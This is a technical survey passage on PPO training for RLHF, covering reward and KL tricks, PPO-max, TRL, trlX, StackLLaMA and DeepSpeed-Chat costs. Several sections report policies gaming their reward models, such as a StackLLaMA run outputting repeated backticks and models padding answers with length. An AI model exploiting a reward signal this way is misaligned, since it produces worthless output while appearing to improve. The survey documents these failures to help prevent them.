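$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma_r},\,-\delta,\,\delta\right)$$

Clipping the normalised reward scores at $\delta = 0.3$ made training temporarily stable. This limit is severe. If the scores follow a bell curve, about three quarters of the responses receive exactly 0.3 or −0.3, so the reward becomes little more than a label of good or bad. A response that exploits the reward model then gains nothing extra from an extreme score. But the warning metrics kept rising slowly, which suggests that clipping only delayed the collapse. Looser limits led to higher rewards later in training and larger changes to the policy, but not to reliably better answers.

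Normalizing advantages and clipping them tightly had a similar effect, but the clipping limit was harder to tune, so Zheng and colleagues recommend correcting the rewards instead.

The second group of tricks constrained the policy. A KL penalty on each token, with a coefficient of 0.05, was the one that kept long runs stable. Responses improved while the KL from the SFT model stayed close to zero. The smaller the coefficient, the further the policy drifted and the more reward it earned. Changing PPO's clipping range had little effect and couldn't replace the KL penalty.

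An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens, could also stabilise training, but it showed no obvious advantage over the KL penalty even when well tuned, and changing its limit by only 10% made runs fail. The team also fixed PPO's old policy to the reference model to imitate a buffer of very old rollouts. This caused fluctuations only late in training. Combining it with the KL penalty made training steadier but the final policy worse.

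The last group concerned how the policy and critic are initialised. Running PPO on a model without SFT badly damaged its language ability. Initialising the critic from the reward model or the SFT model gave similar results. Training the critic alone before PPO, until its prediction error was close to zero, made the early updates steadier. The team recommends this instead of a learning-rate warmup.

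### PPO-max and its results

Zheng and colleagues combined their choices into a recipe that they call PPO-max:

1. Start the policy from the SFT model and the critic from the reward model, and train the critic alone first.
2. Normalize each group of rewards with the mean and variance of past rewards, and clip the results.
3. Subtract a KL penalty for each token.
4. Keep only a small buffer of rollouts.
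5. Clip the critic's loss and the overall size of the gradient.
6. Add ordinary next-token training on pretraining data, as in InstructGPT.

Reward clipping limits how much KL drift a higher reward can offset. With a clipping threshold of $\delta = 0.3$ and a KL coefficient of 0.05, the reward can rise by at most 0.6, which a KL of 12 cancels. Without the clip, an extreme score could outweigh the KL penalty for a much larger drift. PPO-max stayed stable for 10,000 steps.

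Ablations do not support every ingredient of PPO-max. Gradient clipping made no visible difference. Value clipping is harder to justify, because it conflicted with changes to the advantages when the team combined the tricks. Only two of those combinations converged: reward scaling with value clipping, and normalizing and clipping both rewards and advantages. The team then advised against mixing such changes, yet PPO-max mixes reward normalization with value clipping.

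On English prompts about harmlessness, human evaluators preferred the PPO-max model in 62% of cases and the SFT model in 5%. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO-max training reduced the English model's losses to ChatGPT on harmlessness from 45% to 24%, though ChatGPT was still better overall.

These results show that PPO-max improved on SFT, but not that its tricks were responsible, because ordinary PPO was not part of the human comparison. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they aimed more for stability than for the best final model. PPO also lowered the Chinese model's score on C-Eval, a set of multiple-choice exams, and mixing in pretraining data reduced the decline. (That comparison lists PPO-max and the version with pretraining data separately, although the recipe includes both.)

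### How the published recipes compare

The best-known later list comes from Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024), who describe a library for training large models in *OpenRLHF*. It names eleven tricks:

- a reward only at the end-of-text token
- reinforcement learning on individual tokens
- a KL penalty
- a pretraining loss
- reward normalization
- advantage normalization across all machines
- a learning rate that warms up and then falls along a cosine curve
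- a critic that starts from the reward model
- a higher learning rate for the critic than for the policy
- a policy that stays frozen at first while the critic learns
- GAE

OpenRLHF's PPO model beat its SFT model in 63.5% of comparisons on 160 prompts, with a standard error of 3.8 points. The comparison tests the complete recipe, and the paper has no ablation of any single trick.

The table compares the list with the tests on robots and chat models. A dash means the works discussed here contain no relevant test.

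| Trick | Simulated robots | Zheng and colleagues | On OpenRLHF's list? | Other tests on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Helped on one robot in five | Critical in long runs | Yes | A falling coefficient beat a fixed one |
| Entropy bonus | Helped on one robot in five | Fragile, no better than KL | No | – |
| Reward scaling | Helped | No effect | No | – |
| Reward normalization | – | Delayed collapse when clipped | Yes | Whitened rewards gave shorter, less preferred summaries |
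| Advantage normalization | Little effect | Similar to reward clipping when clipped hard | Yes | Depends on the reward |
| Value clipping | Harmful in the larger study | Clashed with changes to advantages | No | – |
| Gradient clipping | Small gain | No visible effect | No | – |
| Critic from reward model | – | No better than from SFT model | Yes | Better in *Tulu 3* |
| Training the critic first | – | Steadier start | Yes | Worse results after a 25-step freeze |
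| Pretraining loss | – | Reduced benchmark decline | Yes | Same result for InstructGPT |
| Falling learning rate | Helped | – | Yes | – |
| Faster learning for the critic | – | Used without a test | Yes | – |

Some entries are less comparable than their names suggest. Zheng and colleagues normalize rewards to mean 0 and unit variance, while *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the same term for scaling them to between 0 and 1. OpenRLHF's list calls the KL penalty a loss term, although the paper's formula subtracts it from the reward. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that a penalty in the reward passes through GAE and becomes part of the advantage, while a penalty in the loss acts on the policy separately.

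The disagreement about the critic may come from what each team measured. Zheng and colleagues looked mainly at whether training converged, and it did from both starting points. *Tulu 3* compared final scores, which were higher when the critic started from the reward model. Developers still often start the critic from the SFT policy, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

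The results on training the critic first are harder to reconcile. Zheng and colleagues trained it until its error was near zero, while the experiment with the worse outcome stopped this initial training after 25 steps. Perhaps freezing the policy briefly uses up training time without making the critic accurate enough. For long reasoning, *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) also traces the problem to how the critic is trained.

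### KL coefficients of 0.001 and 0.05

Zheng and colleagues contrast their finding on the KL penalty with Anthropic's, writing that Anthropic used a coefficient of 0.001 and found no significant effect. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) makes a weaker claim, that the penalty "likely has a very minor impact" because the KL usually stayed below 100, and that it might be unnecessary. The paper bases this on the size of the penalty, not on a comparison of runs with and without it.

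Anthropic had reason to expect almost no effect from its KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001, a KL of 100 lowers the reward by 0.1. If Anthropic's scores follow the usual pairwise loss, a lead of 0.1 means that people prefer a response only 52.5% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.05, the same KL would lower the reward by 5. Anthropic's expectation therefore doesn't contradict Fudan's result that a penalty 50 times as large restrains the policy.

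The models may also have needed different amounts of constraint. Anthropic's researchers thought RLHF might be difficult on smaller models because their responses tend to differ from the reward model's training data. Fudan's 7B policy did drift into responses that its reward model couldn't score reliably.

Other published coefficients vary just as widely. InstructGPT used 0.02, and OpenRLHF's example script uses 0.01. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) uses 0.2 with a different policy gradient algorithm. Comparing these numbers requires knowing each project's reward scale. PPO-max normalizes its rewards before subtracting the penalty, so its 0.05 is a fraction of one standard deviation.

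Even a critical penalty may not improve the best model a run produces. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger penalty had much the same effect as stopping earlier. That fits Fudan's result, where the penalty mainly helped by letting training continue without collapse. A team that stops a short run before it collapses may not need the penalty.

A recent experiment suggests that the choice of reference model matters as well. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared three versions of the penalty: a fixed coefficient, a coefficient that falls over time, and a fixed coefficient with a reference model that the program periodically replaces with the current policy. For a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best possible policy under a KL penalty is

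$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If $\pi^*$ becomes the new reference and training starts again, the exponent doubles, which gives the same optimum as halving $\beta$ with the original reference. The team therefore compared resetting the reference each round with keeping the original reference and using a coefficient of $\beta/i$ in round $i$. The falling coefficient did notably better than a fixed one, but resetting did better still. Since the two methods have the same theoretical optimum, the gain must come from the training path. According to the paper, a recent reference keeps the policy near responses that the reward model already scored well.

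### When normalizing advantages helps

Most recipes include advantage normalization, but the evidence for it varies by task. It made little difference in tests on simulated robots, whereas Xu and colleagues' 2024 comparison of PPO and DPO found that it improved PPO on language models. Later tests on mathematics problems show that it can also do harm.

*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) describes a reward that gives correct answers slightly less if they are long. Suppose that a parameter $\alpha$ sets the strength of this deduction, and that the rewards of correct answers are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. Their mean is $1-\alpha/2$ and their standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$. The shortest correct answer then has a normalized advantage of

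$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$$

The result doesn't contain $\alpha$, so if a developer makes the length penalty ten times weaker, normalization will scale it back up. In the paper's ablation, normalization quickly shortened the responses and lowered their accuracy.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, found a related problem when rewards only mark answers right or wrong. They tested tricks separately on Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, with eight responses to each problem and no critic. If seven of the eight are right, the standard deviation of the rewards is only 0.33, and the one wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65. With four right and four wrong, every wrong answer gets −1. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the most weight to rare outcomes on problems that are very easy or very hard. On easy training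 data, training was more stable without the division.

The study's preferred compromise subtracts the average reward for the same problem but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. When every token in the batch also had equal weight in the loss, it beat two more elaborate methods across six mathematics benchmarks. But the effects of most tricks depended on the model and the data. Equal token weighting, for example, helped models fresh from pretraining but did little for models that had already been through alignment training.

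These runs show that a developer should reconsider advantage normalization after changing the reward. They don't show whether a chat project should use it, because they don't test PPO with a critic and a learned reward model.

Ratio clipping, PPO's defining feature, may also be replaceable. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* replaces it with a quadratic penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the old one. The penalty matched clipping on reasoning benchmarks and kept training stable for longer. In alignment training, the policy also relied less on longer answers to raise its reward. Together with Fudan's tests of the clipping range, these results suggest that large updates need some limit, but that it need not be clipping.

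### Tricks passed on without a test

Several tricks on OpenRLHF's list were not ablated in any of the works discussed here, although some have good theoretical reasons. For example, giving a reward only at the end of the response follows from how the reward model works. Using a higher learning rate for the critic is more a convention. OpenRLHF sets the critic's rate to 18 times the policy's and Fudan sets it to about 3.3 times, but neither team reports testing the ratio.

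The citations can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Hu and colleagues cite Engstrom and colleagues for their eleven tricks, but only two, reward normalization and the learning-rate schedule, resemble any of the nine optimizations in that study. Most of the other tricks concern language models, which Engstrom and colleagues didn't test. A newer paper, also titled *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), refers readers to a blog post for implementation advice.

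Other projects copied whole recipes. *Safe RLHF* (2023) follows InstructGPT's procedure, including the pretraining loss. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that TRL's PPO whitens advantages and that TRL's documentation calls this important. The researchers had no equivalent step for their own algorithm and left open how much one would help. Copying a working recipe makes sense when each run is expensive, but it also keeps any steps that contribute nothing.

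## What practical knowledge did TRL and trlX spread?

After ChatGPT, TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning), which Hugging Face maintains, and trlX, from the research group CarperAI, spread PPO know-how by building it into their code. Users got a training recipe without having to choose one. If a library whitens advantages, for example, its users apply whitening even if they have never heard of it. Users also learned from example scripts, logged metrics, documentation and one another's bug reports.

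### TRL's first PPO trainer

Leandro von Werra started TRL as a small project for GPT-2. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the first commit was made more than six years earlier. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023) describes the early library as a PyTorch version of the 2019 work by Ziegler and colleagues, for training models to write with a chosen sentiment.

Because of this origin, TRL implemented details of the 2019 code before Hugging Face published its list of them. Its critic was an extra output on the policy's network, its trainer whitened advantages, and a controller adjusted the KL coefficient during training.

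The trainer left much of the work to the user's script, though. The script generated the responses, ran the reward model on them and passed everything to a function called `step`, which made the PPO update. A user could therefore ruin a run with one wrong generation setting, without touching the PPO code. In July 2024, Hugging Face was recommending these settings in its training FAQ:

| Setting | Recommended value | Reason |
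|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | −1 | A minimum length blocks the EOS token |
| Top-k and top-p filters | Off | Filtered sampling can make the KL estimate negative |
| Padding token | The EOS token | Most decoder models have no padding token |

The first two rows prevent the negative KL estimates described earlier. Users copied them closely, and at least one posted script has the same values, including a top-k written as "0.0".

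The advice to reuse the EOS token for padding conflicts with Hugging Face's own research. Both of its reproductions of OpenAI's work used a separate padding token to protect the real EOS tokens. Reusing the EOS token is harmless if the script tracks each response's length, but the FAQ didn't mention the risk, and it still included this advice four months after the summarization study.

The FAQ also suggests keeping the KL divergence between 0 and 10. That range makes sense only for short responses. Over the 32 tokens in the FAQ's example, a KL of 10 is about 0.3 per token. Over a chat answer of 1,000 tokens, it is 0.01 per token, which would allow the policy hardly any change.

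### StackLLaMA as a taught recipe

In April 2023, Edward Beeching, Younes Belkada and colleagues at Hugging Face published *StackLlama*, a tutorial that takes a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model through all three stages of RLHF. The model learns to answer questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The tutorial uses upvotes instead of labelers to determine preferences, so the higher-scoring of two answers to the same question counts as preferred.

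Memory was the first obstacle. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, the version of the tutorial in TRL's documentation, counts 2 bytes per parameter for the weights and 8 for Adam's running averages. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model needed 70 GB, not counting intermediate results, and the largest common GPU had 80 GB.

The tutorial's solution is to load the weights at one byte each, which takes 7 GB, and freeze them. Training changes only low-rank adapters (LoRA), small matrices added to some of the layers. As a rule of thumb, the whole setup then needs 1.2 to 1.4 GB per billion parameters, or about 9 GB for this model. The reference model needs almost no extra memory, because it is the same frozen SFT model that the policy uses, without the adapters.

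| Stage | Data | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | A subset of more than 10 million examples | LoRA rank 16, dropout 0.05, a few thousand steps |
| Reward model | 100,000 pairs of answers, with 50,000 more for testing | LoRA rank 8, dropout 0.1, batches of 4, one pass |
| PPO | Questions only | Trains only the adapters, subtracts a fixed baseline from each score |

Readers could copy several of these choices without being told what problem each one solves. For example, the team used at most ten pairs of answers per question, mainly to limit the amount of data. The limit also helps prevent overfitting. Without it, a question with 20 answers would supply 190 pairs made from the same 20 texts, and InstructGPT's reward model had overfitted on that kind of data.

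For SFT, the tutorial joins many texts with EOS tokens between them and cuts the result into equal chunks. The tutorial describes this as efficient because no computation goes into padding. Since every EOS token counts in the loss, this also avoids the bug in which a model never learns to stop. The baseline in the PPO stage serves the same purpose as OpenAI's shift of the reward model's zero point, but the user has to choose its value by hand.

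Other parts of the recipe didn't last. A year later, Hugging Face's summarization study switched off dropout in every stage. The tutorial's PPO loop also sets each response's length in advance and has no rule for responses without an EOS token, so some answers may well break off in the middle. The loop appears to be adapted from sentiment code, since the part that scores programming answers still carries the comment "Compute sentiment score".

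The tutorial openly described training as unstable, and the team said the released model was the result of many experiments, failed runs and hyperparameter sweeps. In some runs the reward suddenly jumped, and the team found that the responses were mostly three backticks repeated over and over. On Stack Exchange, three backticks mark a block of code. Answers with code usually rank higher than answers without it, so the reward model had learned to give high scores to the backticks themselves.

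They rarely saw this and expected the KL penalty to prevent it in general. In Singhal and colleagues' runs on Stack Exchange data, models also exploited such a reward model by writing longer answers. This is harder to notice in the responses than repeated backticks, because a somewhat longer answer looks like an improvement.

### trlX and very large models

CarperAI built trlX for larger models. In the project's README, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, the developers thank von Werra for the library that inspired theirs. For models of up to 20 billion parameters, trlX uses Accelerate, Hugging Face's tool for spreading training over several GPUs. For larger models, it uses Nvidia's NeMo, which can split one model across many machines. Havrilla and colleagues report training models of up to 70 billion parameters.

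The trlX paper reports experiments on saving memory. The library can use a "Hydra" design, in which the policy, the critic and the reference model share their frozen lower layers and differ only in the upper ones. On a simple sentiment task, with models from 125 million to 20 billion parameters, the team could freeze about half the layers before the best achievable reward fell. For the larger models, this saved nearly 50% of the memory. In December 2022, Hugging Face had listed how many parameters to freeze as an open question.

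Freezing layers also kept the policy closer to the reference model, and in some cases the team could drop the KL penalty. With LoRA, they could train even fewer parameters. On a 6.9-billion-parameter model, rank-1 adapters reached the maximum reward while training only 0.03% of the parameters and cutting memory use to a third. These results come from a sentiment task, which is easier than chat, so chat models may need a larger share of their parameters trained.

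trlX treats tuning as part of the job. Users can give ranges for the settings, and the library launches a set of runs through Ray Tune, a program for automated searches. Another command trains the example tasks on a modified copy of trlX and compares the results with the main version. This check can catch a change that raises no error but makes training worse.

Havrilla and colleagues also name the settings that mattered most to them. They needed batches of at least 128 responses, a learning rate about a tenth of the one for SFT, and rewards divided by a running standard deviation without subtracting the mean. The paper isn't consistent about the details:

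| Setting | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Layers | 8 trained | 8 frozen |
| PPO batch size | At least 128 | 256 |
| Benefit of reward scaling | Significant | Small |

The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model has 32 layers, so the difference in the second row is between training 8 layers and training 24. Readers have to check the repository's configuration files for such details, much as readers of OpenAI's papers had to check the 2019 code. The benefit of reward scaling is doubtful in any case, since Zheng and colleagues saw no effect from it.

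#### Summaries and helpful dialogue

The team evaluated trlX on OpenAI's Reddit summarization data and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. They compared PPO with implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), an offline method that learns the value of each possible next token from a fixed set of labelled responses. ILQL needs no rollouts, and in these tests it needed no reward model, because the preferred response got a reward of +1 and the other −1. These rewards worked better than labelling the same responses with the trained reward model, probably because that model sometimes scored the rejected response higher.

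On summarization, human annotators preferred PPO to SFT in more than 70% of comparisons at about 6 and 20 billion parameters. On dialogue, PPO won at least 60% of comparisons at every size from 160 million parameters up. ILQL did slightly worse than PPO on summaries and about as well on dialogue, with a fraction of the compute. It also exploited the reward less. PPO needed large batches and early stopping.

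In the paper's abstract, Havrilla and colleagues call these win rates comparable to those in the original works. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's summarization figures are against human-written summaries, while trlX's models were compared with their own SFT versions. This looseness also explains how two teams could both claim to be first. Havrilla and colleagues claimed the first known open replications of several RLHF models, and a few months later Hugging Face claimed the first open reproduction of how OpenAI's results improve with model size.

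One finding went against common belief. InstructGPT had made people suspect PPO of damaging a model's general abilities, but in trlX's tests most of the damage came from SFT. These are averages over the six benchmarks in the paper, for the 6.9-billion-parameter model on the dialogue task:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 40.7% |
| SFT | 33.5% |
| SFT, then PPO | 33.7% |
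| PPO without SFT | 41.9% |

Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that PPO without SFT badly damaged their model's language ability. If the main text is right, trlX's PPO left most of the layers frozen, which limits the damage it could do. The benchmarks also test knowledge and short completions, so they are a poor measure of whether the model still writes well. Without SFT, the smaller models could not learn to raise the reward at all.

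It is unclear when development of trlX stopped. CarperAI's README contains no notice that it ended and no reason why. In March 2026, Hugging Face compared TRL with eight other training libraries. The comparison did not include trlX, though it included one library whose last release was eleven months old.

### Errors that users reported

TRL's issue tracker and Hugging Face's forum became a second source of know-how. In January 2021, for instance, von Werra explained on the tracker why the code shifts its log probabilities by one position. A language model's output at each position predicts the next token, so without the shift, the program would train every token with its neighbour's probability.

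The first trainer also had built-in warnings, and the forum post *Unstable PPO training* quotes two of them. If the average probability ratio in a batch exceeded 10, TRL skipped the batch. If the KL estimate turned strongly negative, TRL warned that this "might be a precursor for failed training" and told the user to check the generation settings. The user tried changing those settings, but one change was to add a minimum response length, which the FAQ lists as a cause of the problem.

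Some failures produced no warning. In *PPO Training does not improve SFT model outputs*, a user of version 0.11.3 describes a run that finished without errors and with varying rewards, yet the final model behaved exactly like the SFT model. In *What is the most suitable padding strategy for PPOTrainer?*, another user asks which side to pad on, reasoning that generation calls for left padding, fine-tuning calls for right padding, and PPO does both; the person who replied had asked a chatbot.

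Users also wrote guides for each other. In 2023, a developer of LMFlow, another fine-tuning toolkit, had seen articles on other RLHF libraries but none on TRL, so they wrote a guide in Chinese to the pitfalls of TRL's PPO, *RLHF 实践中的框架使用与一些坑 (TRL, LMFlow)*.

The most lasting fixes were made in the code. In 2024, TRL's developers added an error message for users who pass the same model object as both policy and reference. In that case the two change together, so the measured KL is always zero and the penalty disappears. On a chart, the policy appears not to have moved from its starting point.

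Experienced contributors sometimes had to defend details that others wanted to simplify. Hugging Face's *trl metrics*, a collection of issue-tracker comments, includes an example from January 2025. A contributor called mnoukhov, presumably Michael Noukhovitch, who co-wrote the summarization study, objected that a planned reorganisation would stop PPO from making several updates on the same responses. He said repeated updates were standard practice in RLHF. With only one update per batch, PPO's clipping would have no effect. TRL's PPO still makes four passes over each batch by default.

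### The rewrite and its defaults

In TRL 0.11, released in 2024, Hugging Face deprecated the first PPO trainer in favour of a new one called PPOv2. It said it wanted a consistent interface across TRL's trainers. Version 0.12 removed the old trainer and gave its name, `PPOTrainer`, to the new one. The new class has no `step` function, so scripts like StackLLaMA's run only on older versions.

Hugging Face states in the documentation that it based the rewritten trainer on the summarization reproduction, and tested it with that study's own SFT and reward models. The new trainer therefore takes a separate critic, as in the 2020 work, whereas the first trainer's critic shared the policy's network, as in OpenAI's 2019 code. The new trainer also generates and scores the responses itself, so users no longer have to write that code, where many errors had occurred.

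The defaults in July 2026 were mostly the settings for short Reddit summaries:

| Setting | TRL's default | How it compares with earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $3\times10^{-6}$ | Same as the summarization study |
| Response length | 53 tokens | Same as the study's longest summary |
| KL coefficient | 0.05 | Same as OpenAI's 2020 work |
| KL estimator | $k_1$, with $k_3$ as an option | $k_3$ in the reward led to collapse in Shah and colleagues' tests |
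| Reward whitening | Off | Gave shorter, less preferred summaries in the study |
| Penalty for a missing EOS token | None | The study gave a score of −1 |
| Learning-rate warmup | None | InstructGPT warmed up over 10 iterations |
| Adam | PyTorch's version, constant of $10^{-8}$ | OpenAI's 2019 code used TensorFlow's version |

A user who trains a chat model without changing the response length will cut off every answer after about 40 words. The setting's name doesn't show that 53 was the length of the longest summary in one dataset. Hugging Face documents the origin of its GRPO values better. Its *TRL documentation* notes that the original GRPO paper doesn't give its hyperparameters, so the example for that paper takes them from a later paper on the DeepSeek-R1 model and quotes the relevant passage beside each value.

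TRL's penalty for a missing EOS token is off by default, though Hugging Face recommends it and turns it on in the example commands. Users who rely on the defaults therefore miss it. TRL also applies the penalty differently from the summarization study, subtracting a fixed amount from the reward model's score instead of replacing the score with −1.

If the study's example summary breaks off after "alone", the model scores it −1.83, and if it breaks off after the question mark, 0.24. The study's rule replaces both scores with −1, whereas TRL's rule, with a penalty of 1, subtracts 1 from each, giving −2.83 and −0.76. An unfinished response now always loses a point, which fixes the case in which −1 was better than the model's own score. But the policy can again gain two points by breaking off after a question mark, which the original rule had prevented.

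The defaults don't use TensorFlow's version of Adam either. With PyTorch's formula and a constant of $10^{-8}$, a parameter with a gradient of $10^{-6}$ moves by 99% of the learning rate at the first step, compared with 0.3% under the 2019 settings. The difference may not matter at such a low learning rate. Hugging Face tested the new trainer with a command that doesn't change Adam's settings, and PPO raised a 1-billion-parameter model's preference rate from 33.0% to 64.7%, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

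Hugging Face reasonably took this result as a good sign that the trainer works as intended. The result doesn't show that training is reliable, because it comes from a single run at the size where two of the study's four runs had failed.

Users can also learn from the new trainer's metrics. The trainer logs the reward model's score, the KL penalty and their total separately, which helps users spot a faulty KL estimate. The documentation also distinguishes between two KL measures, one between the policy and the reference model and the other between successive policies. A count of EOS tokens shows how many responses are finished.

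Hugging Face wants to turn such advice into automatic warnings. One planned warning would report that the clip ratio was outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 for 43% of updates and suggest a lower learning rate. That is good advice if the steps are too large, but if the generating and training programs compute different probabilities for the same tokens, a lower learning rate will not fix the mismatch and the warning will mislead the user.

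### PPO leaves the stable set

When Hugging Face released TRL v1.0 at the end of March 2026, the library had more than 75 training methods, divided into stable and experimental groups. Users can rely on the stable trainers to keep working across minor updates, while the experimental ones may change at any time. The stable group includes SFT, DPO, reward modelling, GRPO and RLOO (like GRPO, a method without a critic). Hugging Face had moved PPO to `trl.experimental.ppo` late in 2025. It was still there in July 2026, and the documentation's front page, *TRL*, marks it with a test tube.

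The library's tutorials had shifted from PPO to DPO much earlier. Four months after StackLLaMA, Hugging Face published a guide to training Llama 2 with DPO. The next candidates for the stable group include KTO (a relative of DPO) and several methods in which one model learns from another, but not PPO.

Hugging Face decides a method's status by weighing how much people use it against the work of maintaining it. PPO's place in the experimental group therefore suggests that too few TRL users ran it to justify that work, and isn't a judgement on how well PPO trains models. Maintenance effort may explain a good part of why PPO and RLOO differ in status. The code for RLOO and GRPO is the same almost line for line, so keeping RLOO adds little work as long as GRPO is popular. PPO needs a critic, with its own loss, initialization and memory, and shares less code with the rest of the library.

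Stability also limits how freely the developers can change TRL. Unsloth and Axolotl, two fine-tuning tools with thousands of users, run on TRL's trainers, and Hugging Face found that renaming an argument or changing a default immediately caused failures in both. The same dependence spreads know-how, since a better default reaches people who have never read TRL's documentation. An experimental trainer can change faster, but fewer projects will risk building on it.

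Download counts don't measure how many people used PPO. TRL had about 3 million downloads a month in early 2026, more than 800 times OpenRLHF's 3,600, but fewer than twice as many GitHub stars. Much of the download gap probably comes from automated installations and from tools that include TRL, and the counts don't separate PPO from the other methods.

TRL's history also leaves out people who ran PPO elsewhere. OpenRLHF and veRL, another library for large-scale training, both offer PPO, and developers who needed it for large models had good reasons to prefer them. Hugging Face says TRL can't natively split a single layer's computation across GPUs. Users of veRL have trained 671-billion-parameter models.

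## How did DeepSpeed-Chat and later libraries reduce the cost of PPO?

Training a 7-billion-parameter (7B) chat model with PPO takes about 252 GB of GPU memory before the program processes any text. Most of the running time is spent generating responses rather than learning from them. Developers reduced both memory use and running time without changing the PPO formulas, by changing where the models' weights are stored and using faster software to generate text.

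### Memory for four models

The usual estimate for full training is 16 bytes of memory per parameter. This assumes the Adam optimizer and mixed precision, where most computation uses 16-bit numbers but the optimizer keeps 32-bit ones so that rounding doesn't erase small updates.

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| Copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 |
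| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 |

The reference model and the reward model stay frozen, so they need only their 16-bit weights, or 2 bytes per parameter. If all four models have 7 billion parameters, the total is

$$2 \times (7 \times 16) + 2 \times (7 \times 2) = 224 + 28 = 252\ \text{GB}$$

SFT trains one model and needs 112 GB. DPO adds a frozen reference model and needs 126 GB, half as much as PPO. These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results of each pass, and depend on the number formats. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) kept gradients in 32 bits, which would add 28 GB to PPO's total. The StackLLaMA tutorial's figure of 70 GB for one 7B model left out the gradients and the 32-bit copy of the weights.

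The models can be different sizes, and this affects the total more than anything else. The last two rows below show combinations from speed tests described later in this section.

| Policy and reference model | Critic and reward model | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7B | 252 GB |
| 13B | 13B | 468 GB |
| 13B | 0.35B | 240 GB |
| 13B | 70B | 1,494 GB |

Even the smallest of these totals is three times the memory of an 80 GB GPU. A common solution is ZeRO, a method from Microsoft's DeepSpeed team that divides the weights, gradients and optimizer data among the GPUs. Eight GPUs sharing 252 GB hold about 32 GB each.

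### Why generating rollouts takes most of the time

A language model generates one token at a time, and the GPU has to read all the model's weights for each token. A 7B model has 14 GB of 16-bit weights. At 2 TB per second, roughly the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's A100, reading them takes 7 milliseconds, so generating a 256-token response takes at least 1.8 seconds. During training the whole response is already known, so the GPU can process its tokens in parallel and read the weights only a few times.

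Large batches make generation more efficient because the GPU can use each read of the weights for many responses at once. But each response needs a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for its earlier tokens so that the model doesn't recompute them. The memory these caches take up limits the batch size.

Yao, Yazdani Aminabadi and colleagues (2023) found in *DeepSpeed-Chat* that, with prompts and answers of 256 tokens each, generation was only about 20% of the computation but took most of the time in their test with a 1.3B policy. Hu and colleagues (2025) report that generation often takes over 90% of the time when responses are thousands of tokens long.

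Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) estimates how long one H100, a newer Nvidia GPU, needs to generate 512 responses:

| Tokens per response | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 8,000 | 11 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 32,000 | 45 minutes | 3.7 hours |

At the same speed, 512 Reddit summaries of 53 tokens each would take about four seconds. Response lengths also vary, and the longest response delays any program that waits for the whole batch.

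### DeepSpeed-Chat's scripts and Hybrid Engine

Microsoft's team released DeepSpeed-Chat in spring 2023, in an announcement dated 23 April (DeepSpeed, 2023). A single command took a pretrained model through all three of InstructGPT's stages, and users could also run each stage separately. The Chinese tutorial *一键式 RLHF 训练 DeepSpeed Chat(二)* shows a folder for each stage, with launch scripts for one GPU, one machine or several machines, and sample logs that users could compare with their own.

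The scripts also combined and split datasets. The tutorial's SFT command uses four public datasets and assigns 20% of the examples to SFT and 40% to each of the two later stages. Users still had to format all the prompts the same way, with "Human:" before each question and "Assistant:" before each answer.

DeepSpeed-Chat's main technical addition was the Hybrid Engine, which stores the policy's weights differently for training and for generation. In ZeRO's most memory-saving setting, each GPU stores only a fraction of every layer, and the GPUs collect the full layer from one another just before using it. That works for training, which needs only a few passes through the model. But generation needs a pass for every token, so with a 7B model each GPU would have to receive nearly 14 GB per token, or about 3.6 TB for 256 tokens.

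Tensor parallelism suits generation better. Each GPU keeps a fixed slice of every layer, computes its part of the result and exchanges only the much smaller intermediate results. The Hybrid Engine therefore switches layouts in every PPO iteration:

1. It collects the policy's weights and redistributes them as slices for tensor parallelism. If the whole model fits on one GPU, it doesn't need to slice it.
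2. It generates the responses with DeepSpeed's fast inference code and sets memory aside for the KV cache.
3. It returns to the ZeRO layout, uses the freed memory for training, and updates the policy.

### What the $290 run included

Yao and colleagues published times and approximate prices on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using OPT, a family of open models from Meta:

| Policy | 8 A100 GPUs, 80 GB each | 64 A100 GPUs, 80 GB each |
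|---|---|---|
| 13B | 9 hours, $290 | 1.25 hours, $320 |
| 30B | 18 hours, $580 | 4 hours, $1,024 |
| 66B | 2.1 days, $1,620 | 7.5 hours, $1,920 |
| 175B | – | 20 hours, $5,120 |

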